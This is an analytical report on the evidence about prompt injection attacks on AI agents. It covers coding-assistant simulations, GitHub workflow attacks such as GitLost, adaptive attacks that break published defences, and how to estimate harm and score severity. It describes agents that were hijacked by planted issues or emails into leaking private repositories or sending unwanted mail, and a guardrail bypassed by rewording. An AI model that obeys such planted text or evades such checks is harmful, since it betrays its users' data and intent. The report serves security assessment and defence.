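A simulator's error can vary greatly between attacks. In *QueryIPI*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built imitations of five coding assistants from their leaked system prompts. They put the attack text in the description of an add-on tool and counted an attack as successful if the assistant ran a harmful command. They made 100 attempts on each assistant.

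| Attack | Average success on the imitations | Average success on the real products |
|---|---|---|
| *QueryIPI* | 87% | 50% |
| Earlier attack by some of the same researchers | 50% | 2% |

The simulation overstated the first attack by a factor of less than two and the second by a factor of 25, so nobody could have used the gap for one attack to correct the figure for the other.

The imitations all ran Claude 4 Sonnet at first. Xie and colleagues then tried the same attack text on other models. On the imitation of GitHub Copilot, the success rate fell from 85% with Claude 4 Sonnet to 1% with Grok 4 and 0% with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers suggest that the cause is Copilot's system prompt, which puts all the tool descriptions on one line that each model may interpret differently. Confirming this would require changing the layout and repeating the test.

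The Copilot imitation was an extreme case. On the imitation of another assistant, Cline, the attack's success rate was 95% with Claude 4 Sonnet and remained 95% with GPT-5. Across all five imitations and three new models, the success rate averaged 26%. The near-zero figures for the Copilot imitation don't show that the real Copilot was safe, since the attack succeeded against it 41% of the time.

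### Do most reported attacks fail in practice?

One sceptical argument holds that most reported attacks on AI agents in GitHub workflows don't work in practice. It has four steps:

1. An outsider's attack has to clear four hurdles. The attacker must start the workflow, get text in front of the agent, fool the model, and do real damage with whatever access the agent has.
2. Each hurdle stops many attacks. Most workflows don't start automatically for outsiders, harnesses restrict what the model sees, and newer models are harder to fool. GitHub's default access token covers a single repository and soon expires, and OpenAI quickly blocks leaked keys.
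3. Published reports often don't show an attack clearing every hurdle. Some leave out details or never run the whole attack, and others rely on unusually permissive settings.
4. Therefore, most reported attacks would fail against real workflows.

*PromptPwnd* is a leading example for the third step. It named four vulnerable products but, by Daelman's own account, published a demonstration against only one, Google's Gemini CLI. The demonstration used a private copy of Google's repository with test credentials, and Google fixed the flaw within four days of hearing about it.

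For the other three products, Daelman describes settings that would make an attack possible. Claude's agent becomes exposed if the owner lets people without write permission start it. He says that in Aikido's tests it was "almost always possible" to steal a privileged token from Claude workflows with this setting, but he gives no examples or counts. OpenAI's agent becomes exposed if the owner makes a similar change and also weakens a second setting. GitHub's AI Inference, which passes text to a model and returns the answer, becomes exposed if the owner turns on an optional connection to GitHub's tools.

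CyberScoop quoted Daelman as saying that the attack chain is "practical, exploitable, and already present". He also says in his report that only some workflows have confirmed exploit paths. The two statements are compatible, but someone who reads only the first could easily conclude that all four products were vulnerable as shipped.

The argument also applies to a study that never ran the attacks it reported. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that reads workflow files and traces whether a stranger's text can reach a model and then influence something important. They applied it to 13,392 workflows and found a risky path in 881. Of those, 362 had an effective guard, such as a check on who had started the workflow. The researchers reviewed the remaining 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable.

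The researchers report a precision of 95.6%, which measures how often their program agreed with people who assessed the same workflows, not the share of attacks that would work. They acknowledge that some of the paths may be hard to exploit because, for example, a secret is unavailable or the workflow fails to run.

The study does address the first two hurdles, and its results depend heavily on the product. Claude's agent appeared in 5,212 workflows but in only 13 of the 496 exploitable cases, while AI Inference appeared in 795 workflows and 393 of the cases. The sceptical premise that outsiders usually can't get through therefore fits Claude's agent well but is a poor fit for AI Inference.

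Even the figure for Claude may be too low. Wang and colleagues recommend that workflows give the agent only an issue's number and let it fetch the text itself, so their program may not count such workflows as risky. But Daelman reports that attacks on Claude workflows with the relaxed setting still work when Claude fetches the text.

Fooling the model, the third hurdle, is difficult. Isbarov and colleagues tried to steal information or manipulate reviews through pull request descriptions and issues, the channels that most earlier reports had used. These attacks worked in only 4 of 30 combinations of attack and model, and six of the nine models resisted all of them. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, 2.51% of attacks in coding scenarios succeeded, the lowest rate of the three scenario types. But attackers can retry or look for a more trusted channel.

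The fourth hurdle mainly limits the damage, since the default token can still let an attacker read the repository, comment on it and sometimes change it while the workflow runs.

The last step is the weakest. The hurdles apply to an attack on a typical workflow, but researchers choose targets that lack some of them, so their attacks will succeed more often than the number of hurdles across all workflows suggests. The hurdles also tend to be missing together. For example, an owner who wants an agent to answer every new issue has to let strangers start it, show it what they wrote and give it permission to reply.

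Some evidence points the other way. In April 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan disclosed an attack called Comment and Control. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it worked against agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Maintainers had responded to 26 of Wang and colleagues' cases, and had accepted 24 of these as real or fixed them. A maintainer may accept a report without trying the attack, and those with a real problem may be more likely to reply, but the responses are still some evidence that the attacks work.

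The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that many reports don't establish that an outsider could carry out the attack on a real workflow with its actual settings. Nobody has shown that most of the attacks would fail. That would require listing the reported attacks and testing all of them, or a random sample, on live systems, whereas the argument rests on a few examples. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as one attack. At least 93 of the 519 workflows that Wang and colleagues flagged had copied the same outdated GitHub template, so a single flaw could count as one reported attack or as 93.

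Software like GitInject makes such a test feasible. Researchers could pick 50 of the 496 workflows at random, copy them into isolated repositories with their original settings, and attack them from an outsider's account. If 30 of the 50 attacks worked, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate across all 496 workflows would be about 46% to 72%. That would rule out nearly all the attacks failing, but leave some doubt about whether most would work.

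## Whether an attack still works later, and what an adapting attacker changes

If the email that hid the landlord's notice stops working in March, that is very weak evidence that nobody can hijack the assistant by email any more. The mail service may have started blocking that exact wording, or the vendor may have closed the gap the email went through.

An attack's exact wording, the product weakness it exploits, and the general class of weakness can each persist or disappear separately. The wording is the most fragile, because a new filter or a retrained model can stop it from working even if nobody was trying to. A product weakness, such as a tool that changes a message's status without asking the tenant, usually lasts until the vendor repairs it, and attackers can exploit it with many different texts in the meantime. The general class of weakness, which is that a model may treat a stranger's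 text as instructions, has persisted in every model since GPT-3.

### Demonstrations that nobody can repeat

A vendor that runs an assistant on its own servers can change it for every user overnight. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's own automated attacker found against Atlas's browser agent. A planted email got the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. By the time OpenAI published this, it had retrained the agent against newly discovered attacks and released the new version to all users. If an outsider had tried the attack on the day of publication and failed, that failure would not have shown whether the attack worked a month earlier.

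Publishing the attack code only partly solves this problem. Isbarov and colleagues released all eleven attacks and the software that runs them, and anyone can retrieve the same version of both. But the result of a rerun also depends on which model the provider currently supplies under a given name, on workflow components that their owners can edit, and on how GitHub behaves at the time.

Abdelnabi and colleagues had a similar problem with one of the defences in their email challenge, a Microsoft classifier that they couldn't release. They published its verdict on every submission instead, so others can check their statistics but can't test new messages against the classifier. Their attacks on Phi-3 are easier to repeat because anyone can download and keep that model.

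When an old attack fails on a hosted product, the vendor may have fixed the flaw or changed something else that happened to stop the attack. The original success may also have been lucky or mistaken, which the vendor can help to rule out by confirming the flaw. For example, *ShadowLeak* (2025), by the security company Radware, describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that exposed Gmail data, and reports that OpenAI confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

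### Old wording on newer models

Developers train new models to resist known attacks, so the wording of a published attack should gradually stop working, and it mostly does. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published jailbreaking methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates were generally lower on the newer ones. In prompt injection, newer Claude and GPT models resisted GitInject attacks that had worked on older ones, and the Gray Swan competition's attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Selection probably explains part of the Gemini drop, because participants had attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro.

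A newer model can also be easier to attack than its predecessor. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested jailbreaks on three Claude models, and the newest, Fable 5.1, was the least resistant. On the attacks tried against all three, 8.19% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against Fable 5. For a single persuasive message with no revision, the rate was 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. A model that is easier to jailbreak isn't necessarily easier to hijack through an email, but the result is a reason to retest old attacks after an update.

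Some attack techniques still work years after they become public. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) found that several of its 20 most effective attack texts used techniques that had been public since at least 2023. The 20 texts succeeded in 5% to 15% of runs.

Injections collected from live web pages have been less effective. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) replayed some of them, and they worked in 50 of 1,200 trials on small models (4.2%) and in 5 of 800 on closed-source models (0.6%). These low rates suggest that such text is mostly harmless in its current form, though that could change if someone improves it.

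### What revision added in BrowseSafe++

*BrowseSafe++*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Perplexity, Purdue University and Rutgers University, tested both the original texts and revised versions. The researchers started with more than a million pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Three models each checked every page twice for an instruction meant to redirect an agent, and the researchers kept the pages with at least four positive results out of six, about 5% of the total.

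They then rewrote the rest of each page to remove private information, left the injection unchanged, and made a clean copy of the page for comparison. The benchmark has 38,675 pairs of pages, of which 32,187 contain injections from live pages and the rest come from an earlier benchmark.

The dates of the live injections give some idea of how attacks change. The last quarter of the collection contains 3,761 distinct texts but only 19 new combinations of attack type, placement and goal. The paper stresses that new combinations keep appearing, but the figures also suggest that attackers were mostly writing new texts of familiar kinds.

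For the attack test, the researchers sampled 1,024 tasks and ran each on seven agents in a sandbox with invented files, messages and private data. Each agent first received the original injection. If that failed, an automated attacker revised the text and tried again until it succeeded or the total reached 64 attempts. The researchers defined success for each task in advance and checked for it in the agent's final answer, the state of the sandbox, or both.

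| Agent's model | Original text, one try | Any success within 64 attempts | Goals needing a change in an application | Goals needing only a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% | 40.57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% | 81.43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% | 86.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% | 96.86% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% | 98.00% |
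| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% | 96.86% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% | 97.00% |

The last two columns split the 64-attempt results by goal. The models differ most on goals that involve changing something in an application, such as marking the landlord's notice as read. The percentages imply that 291 tasks had such goals, so attacks achieved about 23 of them on Sonnet 5 and about 266 on Kimi K2.

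Some tasks were vulnerable whichever model the agent used. Attacks succeeded against all seven agents on 284 tasks, even though the attacker worked on each agent separately. Attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 on only about 314 tasks, so those 284 made up roughly nine in ten of its failures.

The first column may make the original texts look weaker than they are, because it counts only attacks that achieved their whole goal. In another test, a judge counted any step towards the injection's goal, including an attempted tool call. By that standard, Sonnet 5 followed the injection on at least 19.74% of pages, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 on at least 15.83%, and GPT-6 Astra on at least 1.59%. These figures cover only pages that the same model had recognised as attacks when asked to classify them, so the full rates are probably higher. However, the agent had instructions to carry out every step without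 pausing for confirmation, which may have made it more compliant.

### One try against sixty-four

The attack success rate rose from a few percent with one try to as much as 95.41% with up to 64 tries. The paper attributes this rise to adaptation, but an attacker who sent the original text 64 times would also have succeeded more often than one who sent it once. The researchers didn't test that, so the paper doesn't show how much of the rise came from revising the text and how much from trying more times.

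The formula for repeated tries can partly separate them, because it gives the most that repetition alone could achieve. It assumes independent tries, which is reasonable here because the researchers reset the sandbox before each one.

For GPT-5.5, a 0.49% chance of success per try gives at most a 27% chance of success within 64 tries, well below the measured 65.23%. The 0.49% comes from only five successes, but even the top of its confidence interval, 1.1%, would give about 52%, so revising the attack must have helped. The evidence is even stronger for Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, where repetition alone could achieve at most 31%.

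For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, repetition alone could in principle reach a 93% success rate in 64 attempts, about the same as the measured rate. But the paper also reports that the attacker had succeeded on 78.91% of tasks after eight attempts, when repetition alone could have reached at most 28%.

Sonnet 5 is the one case where extra tries could in theory explain the whole increase, because the formula gives 73% for repetition alone and the measured rate was only 30.66%. This is unlikely, since repeated attempts usually succeed far less often than the formula predicts. Replaying the unrevised text 64 times on the same tasks would settle the question.

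The high figures also don't measure how reliably the revised texts work. The search stopped at the first success, so a rate of 65.23% means that an attempt worked once on about two thirds of the tasks. Some of those successes were probably lucky.

### Which attackers can practise

The automated attacker in BrowseSafe++ could fail without penalty, and after each failure it received feedback on what the agent had done and how close the attack had come to succeeding. A stranger emailing the tenant usually gets no feedback. If the attack makes the assistant send the stranger a file, the stranger knows it worked when the file arrives, but still can't tell why other attempts failed.

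Attackers can get more feedback by practising away from the target. Many could open their own account with the same mail service and send it test messages to see how the assistant handles them. Someone targeting an agent built on an open model could run that model privately, with no vendor watching. Attackers still wouldn't know the tenant's exact request, settings or other mail.

An attacker who has practised may send the tenant only one email. The risk from that email depends on how often a text that eventually worked during practice also works on the first try in someone else's mailbox. BrowseSafe++ doesn't measure this, so its 64-attempt rates don't show the risk from a single email, even one from a skilled attacker.

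Vendors testing their own products get the most feedback on their attacks. OpenAI says its automated attacker can see the agent's reasoning, which the company hides from outsiders, and hopes this will help it find attacks before outsiders do. This access may also make a vendor's internal attack success rate higher than an outsider could achieve with the same number of attempts.

### Twelve defences that adaptive attacks broke

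Designers often test a defence only on attacks that already exist. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted attacks to each defence and raised the rate above 90% for most of them. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the reported rate on AgentDojo was 2%, and the adaptive attack raised it to 96%. Earlier, CAISI's new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similarly raised the success rate from 11% to 81%.

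Two of the 12 defences mainly target jailbreaking. For those designed for agents, the researchers compared one of AgentDojo's standard attacks with an automated search of up to 800 attempts per task, using 80 tasks from the benchmark. The table gives the attacks' success rates against four of the defences and with no defence.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
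|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text is untrusted) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard (filters suspicious text) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack failed every time on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. Someone who tested only that attack could have added any of these defences, measured a success rate of zero, and wrongly credited the defence.

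Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences, such as spotlighting and sandwiching, add no protection. Their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro fit that conclusion, but on GPT-5 Mini the attack success rate fell from 75% to 47% with spotlighting, which is too large a drop to dismiss on 80 tasks. The drop may still not reflect a real benefit, because they ran one search per task and say that results vary a lot between searches.

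They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. For each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that participants and the automated search both attacked, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. Among participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75%.

Nasr and colleagues set out to test whether the defences can be broken, and these results show that they can. They assumed an attacker with large computing resources and chose not to study how hard each defence is to break. As in BrowseSafe++, the adaptive attacker had many more tries than the fixed one.

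The study also excluded an important group of defences, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads anything untrusted. An email assistant of this kind, asked for a summary, would plan to list, open and summarise the messages, and the stranger's email couldn't add the step of marking the landlord's notice as read. Nasr and colleagues left these defences out because their attack was bound to fail on most of the chosen tasks. They point out that such defences suit only some jobs. For example, an assistant told to deal with whatever the landlord wants can't plan its actions before reading the landlord's email.

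### "It was patched, so it no longer matters"

A demonstration may still matter after a vendor fixes the published attack. The fix may not work, some affected users may not have it, and it may not stop other attacks on the same weakness. Even if the attack no longer works, the demonstration may still be informative.

Fixes sometimes fail, and a single retest may not reveal it. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib of the browser company Brave, disclosed an injection flaw in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. According to a timeline published by Swipe Insight, they reported it on 25 July 2025 and Perplexity released a fix two days later, which proved incomplete the next day. The flaw seemed to be gone on 13 August, but tests around the public disclosure on 20 August found the fix still incomplete. Brave competes with Perplexity, so an independent retest would have been more convincing.

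A patch written in ordinary language can also fail because the model doesn't follow it. *SkillSecurer* (2026) patched vulnerable skills, packaged instructions that an agent loads for a particular job. Across five skills and six models, the attack worked in 13 of 30 runs before patching and 3 of 30 after. In one of those three, the model ran the script despite the patch's instruction to show a warning and wait for the user's consent. In the other two, the patch's warning was in a troubleshooting section that the agent never consulted.

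Whether a fix reaches everyone depends on how people get the software. OpenAI could update Atlas for all its users at once, but nobody can do that for an open model that people have downloaded, or for the dozens of GitHub workflows that had copied one outdated template.

The assumption about other attacks is the weakest. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) says OpenAI received the report of that flaw in June and patched it in early August. In September, Radware reported another ChatGPT attack, ZombieAgent, which got round existing protections. OpenAI patched it in mid-December, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*. Comet had a similar history. According to PPC Land, Brave found in October 2025 that instructions hidden in images could reach the assistant through its screenshot feature.

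Some fixes stop a whole group of attacks. For example, if a workflow no longer saves its GitHub access token to disk, rewording the attack won't let it read the token from there. A fix that removes something the attack depends on is therefore more likely to give lasting protection than one that trains a model or sets a filter to recognise the published text.

Even after a complete fix, a demonstrated attack is still evidence that the product was vulnerable and a reason to test similar products. But someone who only wants to know whether one published attack text still threatens one product can reasonably stop worrying about it once the fix has passed repeated tests.

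### "Someone can always adapt, so patches do not matter"

The opposite argument starts from the claim that someone can get round any patch. OpenAI largely agrees, writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The results from Nasr and colleagues support the claim for a wide range of filters, prompts and training methods, but not for the defences they didn't test.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also report a combination of defences that held. In the first round of their challenge, one of the harder scenarios protected GPT-4o-mini with all the defences at once, and about one in six of the teams that tried it succeeded. The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second round for five weeks. Nobody beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences on, even though participants knew which defences they faced and weren't penalised for failing. More time or better attackers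 might have changed that, but the evidence doesn't show that adapting attackers always succeed.

The argument also depends on the premise that a defence is worthless if someone can eventually beat it. *BrowseSafe++* tests this directly by repeating the attacks on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with a filter that replaces suspicious pages with a notice.

| Attempts allowed | Attack success without the filter | Attack success with the filter |
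|---|---|---|
| 1 (original text) | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| 8 | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| 64 | 93.55% | 84.18% |

The filter blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections, which would look excellent in a test of fixed attacks, but it made much less difference when an attacker had 64 attempts. Not every attacker gets that many. If these rates held for a fixed text that reached ten thousand agents, the filter would cut successful attacks from about 400 to 137.

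Defences can also increase the number of attempts attackers need before they succeed. In the first round of the email challenge, teams that beat the text classifier made an average of 89 submissions before their first success, compared with 506 for teams that beat a language model used as a filter. The averages leave out teams that never succeeded, so they probably understate the difficulty.

How much the extra work matters depends on the attacker. A few hundred more attempts may cost very little on a private copy of an open model. On a live service, each attempt costs money and gives the vendor another chance to notice the attack. Someone sending the same scam to many people may move on to an easier product, while someone determined to reach one particular tenant may keep trying.

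Patches also have drawbacks for users. The BrowseSafe++ filter wrongly blocked 6.93% of clean pages, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 97.85% to 91.21%. The filter did make attacks harder, raising the attacker's average number of attempts per task from 9.7 to 17.0, with each failure counted as 64 attempts.

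## How to judge the harm from a demonstration

An attack that hijacks 400 out of 10,000 agents, or 137 with a filter in place, might do their users a great deal of harm or none. People use "impact" for three different quantities in discussing such an attack, and the three can differ by a factor of a thousand.

The *observed effect* is what happened in the demonstration. In the landlord example, one notice disappeared from the list of unread mail. The *worst effect of the same access* is the most damage an attacker could do with the tools and permissions the agent already had. An attacker might use the tenant's assistant to hide every letter about an eviction hearing until the date had passed, but couldn't send mail as the tenant, because the assistant has no tool for sending it. The *expected harm* is the average total loss across all the deployments the attack might reach, including the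 many where it fails.

A demonstration is direct evidence only of the observed effect. To infer the worst possible effect, a reader has to know the agent's permissions and assume the model would also obey a more damaging instruction. Estimating the expected harm requires information about other people's agents, and the demonstrator seldom has it.

### From ten thousand readers to six losses

Suppose an attacker plants text on a web page that 10,000 agents read, and a test has shown that the text hijacks an agent 10% of the time. This would justify an estimate of 1,000 victims only if every agent had the same settings as the one in the test and every hijacking did damage.

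Suppose instead that only 2% of the agents have the settings the attack depends on, such as a tool that acts without asking the user. That leaves 200 exposed agents, and the text hijacks 20 of them. Half of those 20 have permission to do something costly. In four of the remaining ten cases, the user notices in time to undo it. The expected number of losses is six:

agents that read the text × share with vulnerable settings × success rate per exposure × share of hijackings that cause a loss

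10,000 × 2% × 10% × 30% = 6

The 30% combines the agents' permissions (50%) with the chance that nobody catches the attack in time (60%).

Each percentage has to apply to the agents left over from the stage before. If a researcher measured the 10% on a random sample of real deployments, that figure would already reflect the safe settings most of them have, and multiplying it by 2% would count those settings twice.

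Changing one or two of the numbers can change the answer a lot.

| Scenario | Agents that read the text | With vulnerable settings | Success per exposure | Hijackings that cause a loss | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10,000 | 2% | 10% | 30% | 6 |
| Every agent can do something costly | 10,000 | 2% | 10% | 60% | 12 |
| Vulnerable settings are the default | 10,000 | 60% | 10% | 30% | 180 |
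| More resistant model, many more readers | 10 million | 2% | 0.1% | 30% | 60 |

In the last row, the attack fails 999 times out of 1,000 on exposed agents but still causes ten times as many losses as in the original example. A low success rate is therefore not enough reason for a vendor with millions of users to dismiss an attack.

Permissions also affect the size of each loss. If the six losses are unwanted $50 purchases, the attack costs its victims $300 in total. If an attacker instead has a 1% chance of making a single company's payment agent transfer $1 million, the expected loss is $10,000.

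An average also doesn't show how bad the losses could get. If agents run on the same model and read the same text, an attack may well work on all of them or none. Suppose the 10% is the chance that the text works at all, and that if it does, it works on all 200 exposed agents. The expected number of losses is still six, but there is now a 10% chance of 60 losses and a 90% chance of none. An insurer would have to treat that very differently from a steady, low rate of losses.

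Most of these inputs are guesses. If each of the three percentages in the original example could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.2 to 162. The calculation is more useful for identifying which input matters most, so that researchers can then measure it. They can sometimes measure how common vulnerable settings are. Wang, Hou and colleagues, for example, examined the configuration files of 13,392 GitHub workflows and judged 496 of the workflows exploitable.

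### GitLost and the organisation-wide credential

The harm an attack does can depend on one permission. On 6 July 2026 the security company Noma disclosed GitLost, an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows. This feature lets a repository's owner write instructions for an AI agent in ordinary language, and GitHub runs the agent when something happens in the repository.

*GitLost*, by Noma's researcher Levi, describes a workflow that started when an issue was assigned. The agent read the issue's title and text and could post a public comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, both public and private. The researchers opened an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive but contained instructions for the agent. The agent fetched files from other repositories and posted them publicly.

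SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the attack leaked two README files (the introductory notes that come with most code), one from a private repository and one from a public one. A third repository in the same run had no README. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) adds that Noma attacked its own repositories.

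The observed effect was small, and nobody suffered a loss. The same access could cause much more serious harm, because a company's private repositories may contain unreleased products or passwords left in the code.

The attack could reach the private repository only because the owner had given the workflow an extra credential. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* explains that the agent's tools can read the current repository and public ones by default, but need additional authorisation to read private ones. If Noma had run the same attack without that credential, the model might still have obeyed and published a README that was already public. The attack success rate would then have been the same, but the attack would have done almost no harm. An attacker might still have gone after the workflow's own secrets, but not the rest of the organisation's private code.

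Levi writes that the attacker needed no access or credentials. This is true of the private repository, but opening an issue requires a free GitHub account. The owner's side also had to assign the issue, which an automation did in the test. Levi reports that the attack worked with other triggers too.

Another default setting may protect many owners. On public repositories, GitHub hides content from the agent unless it comes from an owner, member or collaborator. It is unclear whether this filter was active when Noma ran its test. Owners who want an agent to sort strangers' bug reports have to turn the filter off, and an outsider would look for workflows set up this way.

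The attack's success rate is also uncertain. GitHub's guardrails blocked the instruction at first. Levi tried an unstated number of variations before getting past them with a small change of wording that made the request look like part of the agent's existing task.

The evidence of the leak was in a public comment, so an owner could easily have noticed it, although Levi describes the leak as silent. Noticing would have helped only a little, because the owner could delete the comment and replace any exposed passwords but couldn't take back code that somebody had already copied.

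The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that GitHub knew Noma planned to publish, but did not reply to questions from The Register and had not added a warning Noma proposed about sharing keys between repositories. Callahan (2026), in *GitLost*, reports that GitHub later updated its documentation to describe the risky configuration, but issued no security advisory or entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* also reports the documentation change. GitHub's earlier guidance had told owners to "scope tokens minimally", meaning that a credential should cover only the repositories a workflow needs.

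GitHub seems to have treated GitLost as a configuration problem for owners to fix, while Noma called it a critical vulnerability. Both are partly right, because GitHub's guardrail failed and the owner chose a broad credential. Kiteworks, which sells access controls, goes too far in blaming all the damage on the agent having more access than it needed, since nothing would have leaked if the model had ignored the issue. Still, an owner can narrow a credential in minutes, while nobody knows how to make a model reliably ignore a stranger's instructions.

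A year earlier, in May 2025, Willison described an attack that followed the same pattern in another product. A user asked Claude to look at a repository's issues through GitHub's MCP server, a connector that gives a model access to GitHub. An issue planted by a stranger led the model to publish the names of the user's private repositories. The connector could read both the private repositories and the stranger's issue, and it could post in public.

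### What a severity score leaves out

Security teams usually rank flaws by severity, and the standard scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it. The number in most news reports is the base score, which combines how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what privileges the attacker needs, whether a user has to do anything, and how badly the attack could affect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems.

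The CVSS base score doesn't include how many people use the product or how many have vulnerable settings. Under version 3.1, which is still widely used, scorers are told to assume the configuration that the attack needs. For a flaw like GitLost, a scorer would assume that the organisation-wide credential is present, however rare it is. The base score also doesn't include a measured success rate, and scorers can only choose between low and high attack complexity. FIRST warns that a base score measures severity and isn't enough to assess risk.

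CVSS version 4.0, published in 2023, puts evidence about real attacks into a separate metric called exploit maturity. It has three values:

- **Attacked:** someone has reported attempts to exploit the flaw, or tools that make it easier to exploit are available.
- **Proof-of-Concept:** exploit code is public, but there are no known attacks or such tools.
- **Unreported:** none of these is known.

If nobody fills in the exploit maturity metric, the calculation uses the worst value, "Attacked", so a version 4.0 score without that metric isn't evidence that anyone has used the flaw. The definitions also fit prompt injection poorly because they depend on whether exploit code is public. A prompt injection exploit may be a paragraph of English that someone can copy from a screenshot in a blog post.

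EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), the zero-click attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much a flaw's severity can differ from its known exploitation. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates it critical, at 9.3 under CVSS version 3, and lists the version 4.0 score as pending. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) gives the ratings behind the 9.3. The attack works over a network, has low complexity, and needs no privileges or user action. Its effects can spread beyond the vulnerable component, with a high impact on confidentiality, a low impact on integrity and none on availability.

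The high confidentiality rating reflects what Copilot can reach, which TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* lists as emails, stored files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint documents. Under the version 3.1 formula, lowering only the confidentiality impact from high to low would cut the score from 9.3 to 7.2.

Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) also reported no evidence of malicious use, but both reports relied on Microsoft's disclosure, so they aren't independent checks. Microsoft was in the best position to look for attacks, since the service runs on its own servers, but it also had an interest in the answer, and a successful attack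 might have left few traces. The period it had to check was at least limited, because Positive Technologies dates the fix to May 2025, a month before the public learned of the flaw.

EchoLeak's score of 9.3 reflects the serious damage it could have done to a company whose Copilot held sensitive documents, rather than any harm it did. As far as anyone knows, it did none, but the lack of victims doesn't mean that the flaw was minor.

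Evidence about exploitation would not have changed the score much. CVSS version 3.1 has an optional adjustment for the maturity of exploit code, but even its lowest value, "unproven", reduces a score by only 9%, which would take EchoLeak from 9.3 to 8.5. Microsoft gave another Copilot flaw that value in 2025 and still rated it critical, with no known exploitation, according to STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025).

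CVSS was designed for ordinary software and has no metric for how much an agent can do on its own. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, is developing a scoring system for AI agents called AIVSS. An early draft averages the CVSS base score with a rating of the agent, which rises with features such as autonomy, use of tools and lasting memory. It then adjusts the result for exploit maturity. An assistant that asks before it acts would therefore score lower than one with the same flaw that acts alone. This makes AIVSS better than CVSS for comparing two products, but it still doesn't measure expected harm, because the score doesn't depend on how many vulnerable deployments exist.

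Flaws without a CVE entry often get no official score. If Callahan is right about GitLost, anyone who ranks flaws by published score would miss it.

### Should the rating follow the worst plausible effect?

Researchers usually choose harmless demonstrations on purpose. Noma could have put real customer data in its private repository, but publishing a README showed that the attack worked without hurting anyone. A real attacker would ask for something more valuable. Rating GitLost only by the README would make it look trivial because its discoverers were careful, and would give other researchers a reason to take less care.

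Worst-case ratings also suit the people who configure agents, because they control permissions but not what strangers write or how the model responds. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), on the security design of Agentic Workflows, assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and warns of a "large blast radius" if it has too much access. Microsoft (2026) reported a flaw, since fixed, that exposed the API key of a Claude Code workflow. It then advised treating workflows that process untrusted GitHub content as high-risk if they can also reach secrets, read files or communicate externally. A technology executive quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) tells owners to assume that a single well-crafted GitHub issue could expose any private code an agent can read.

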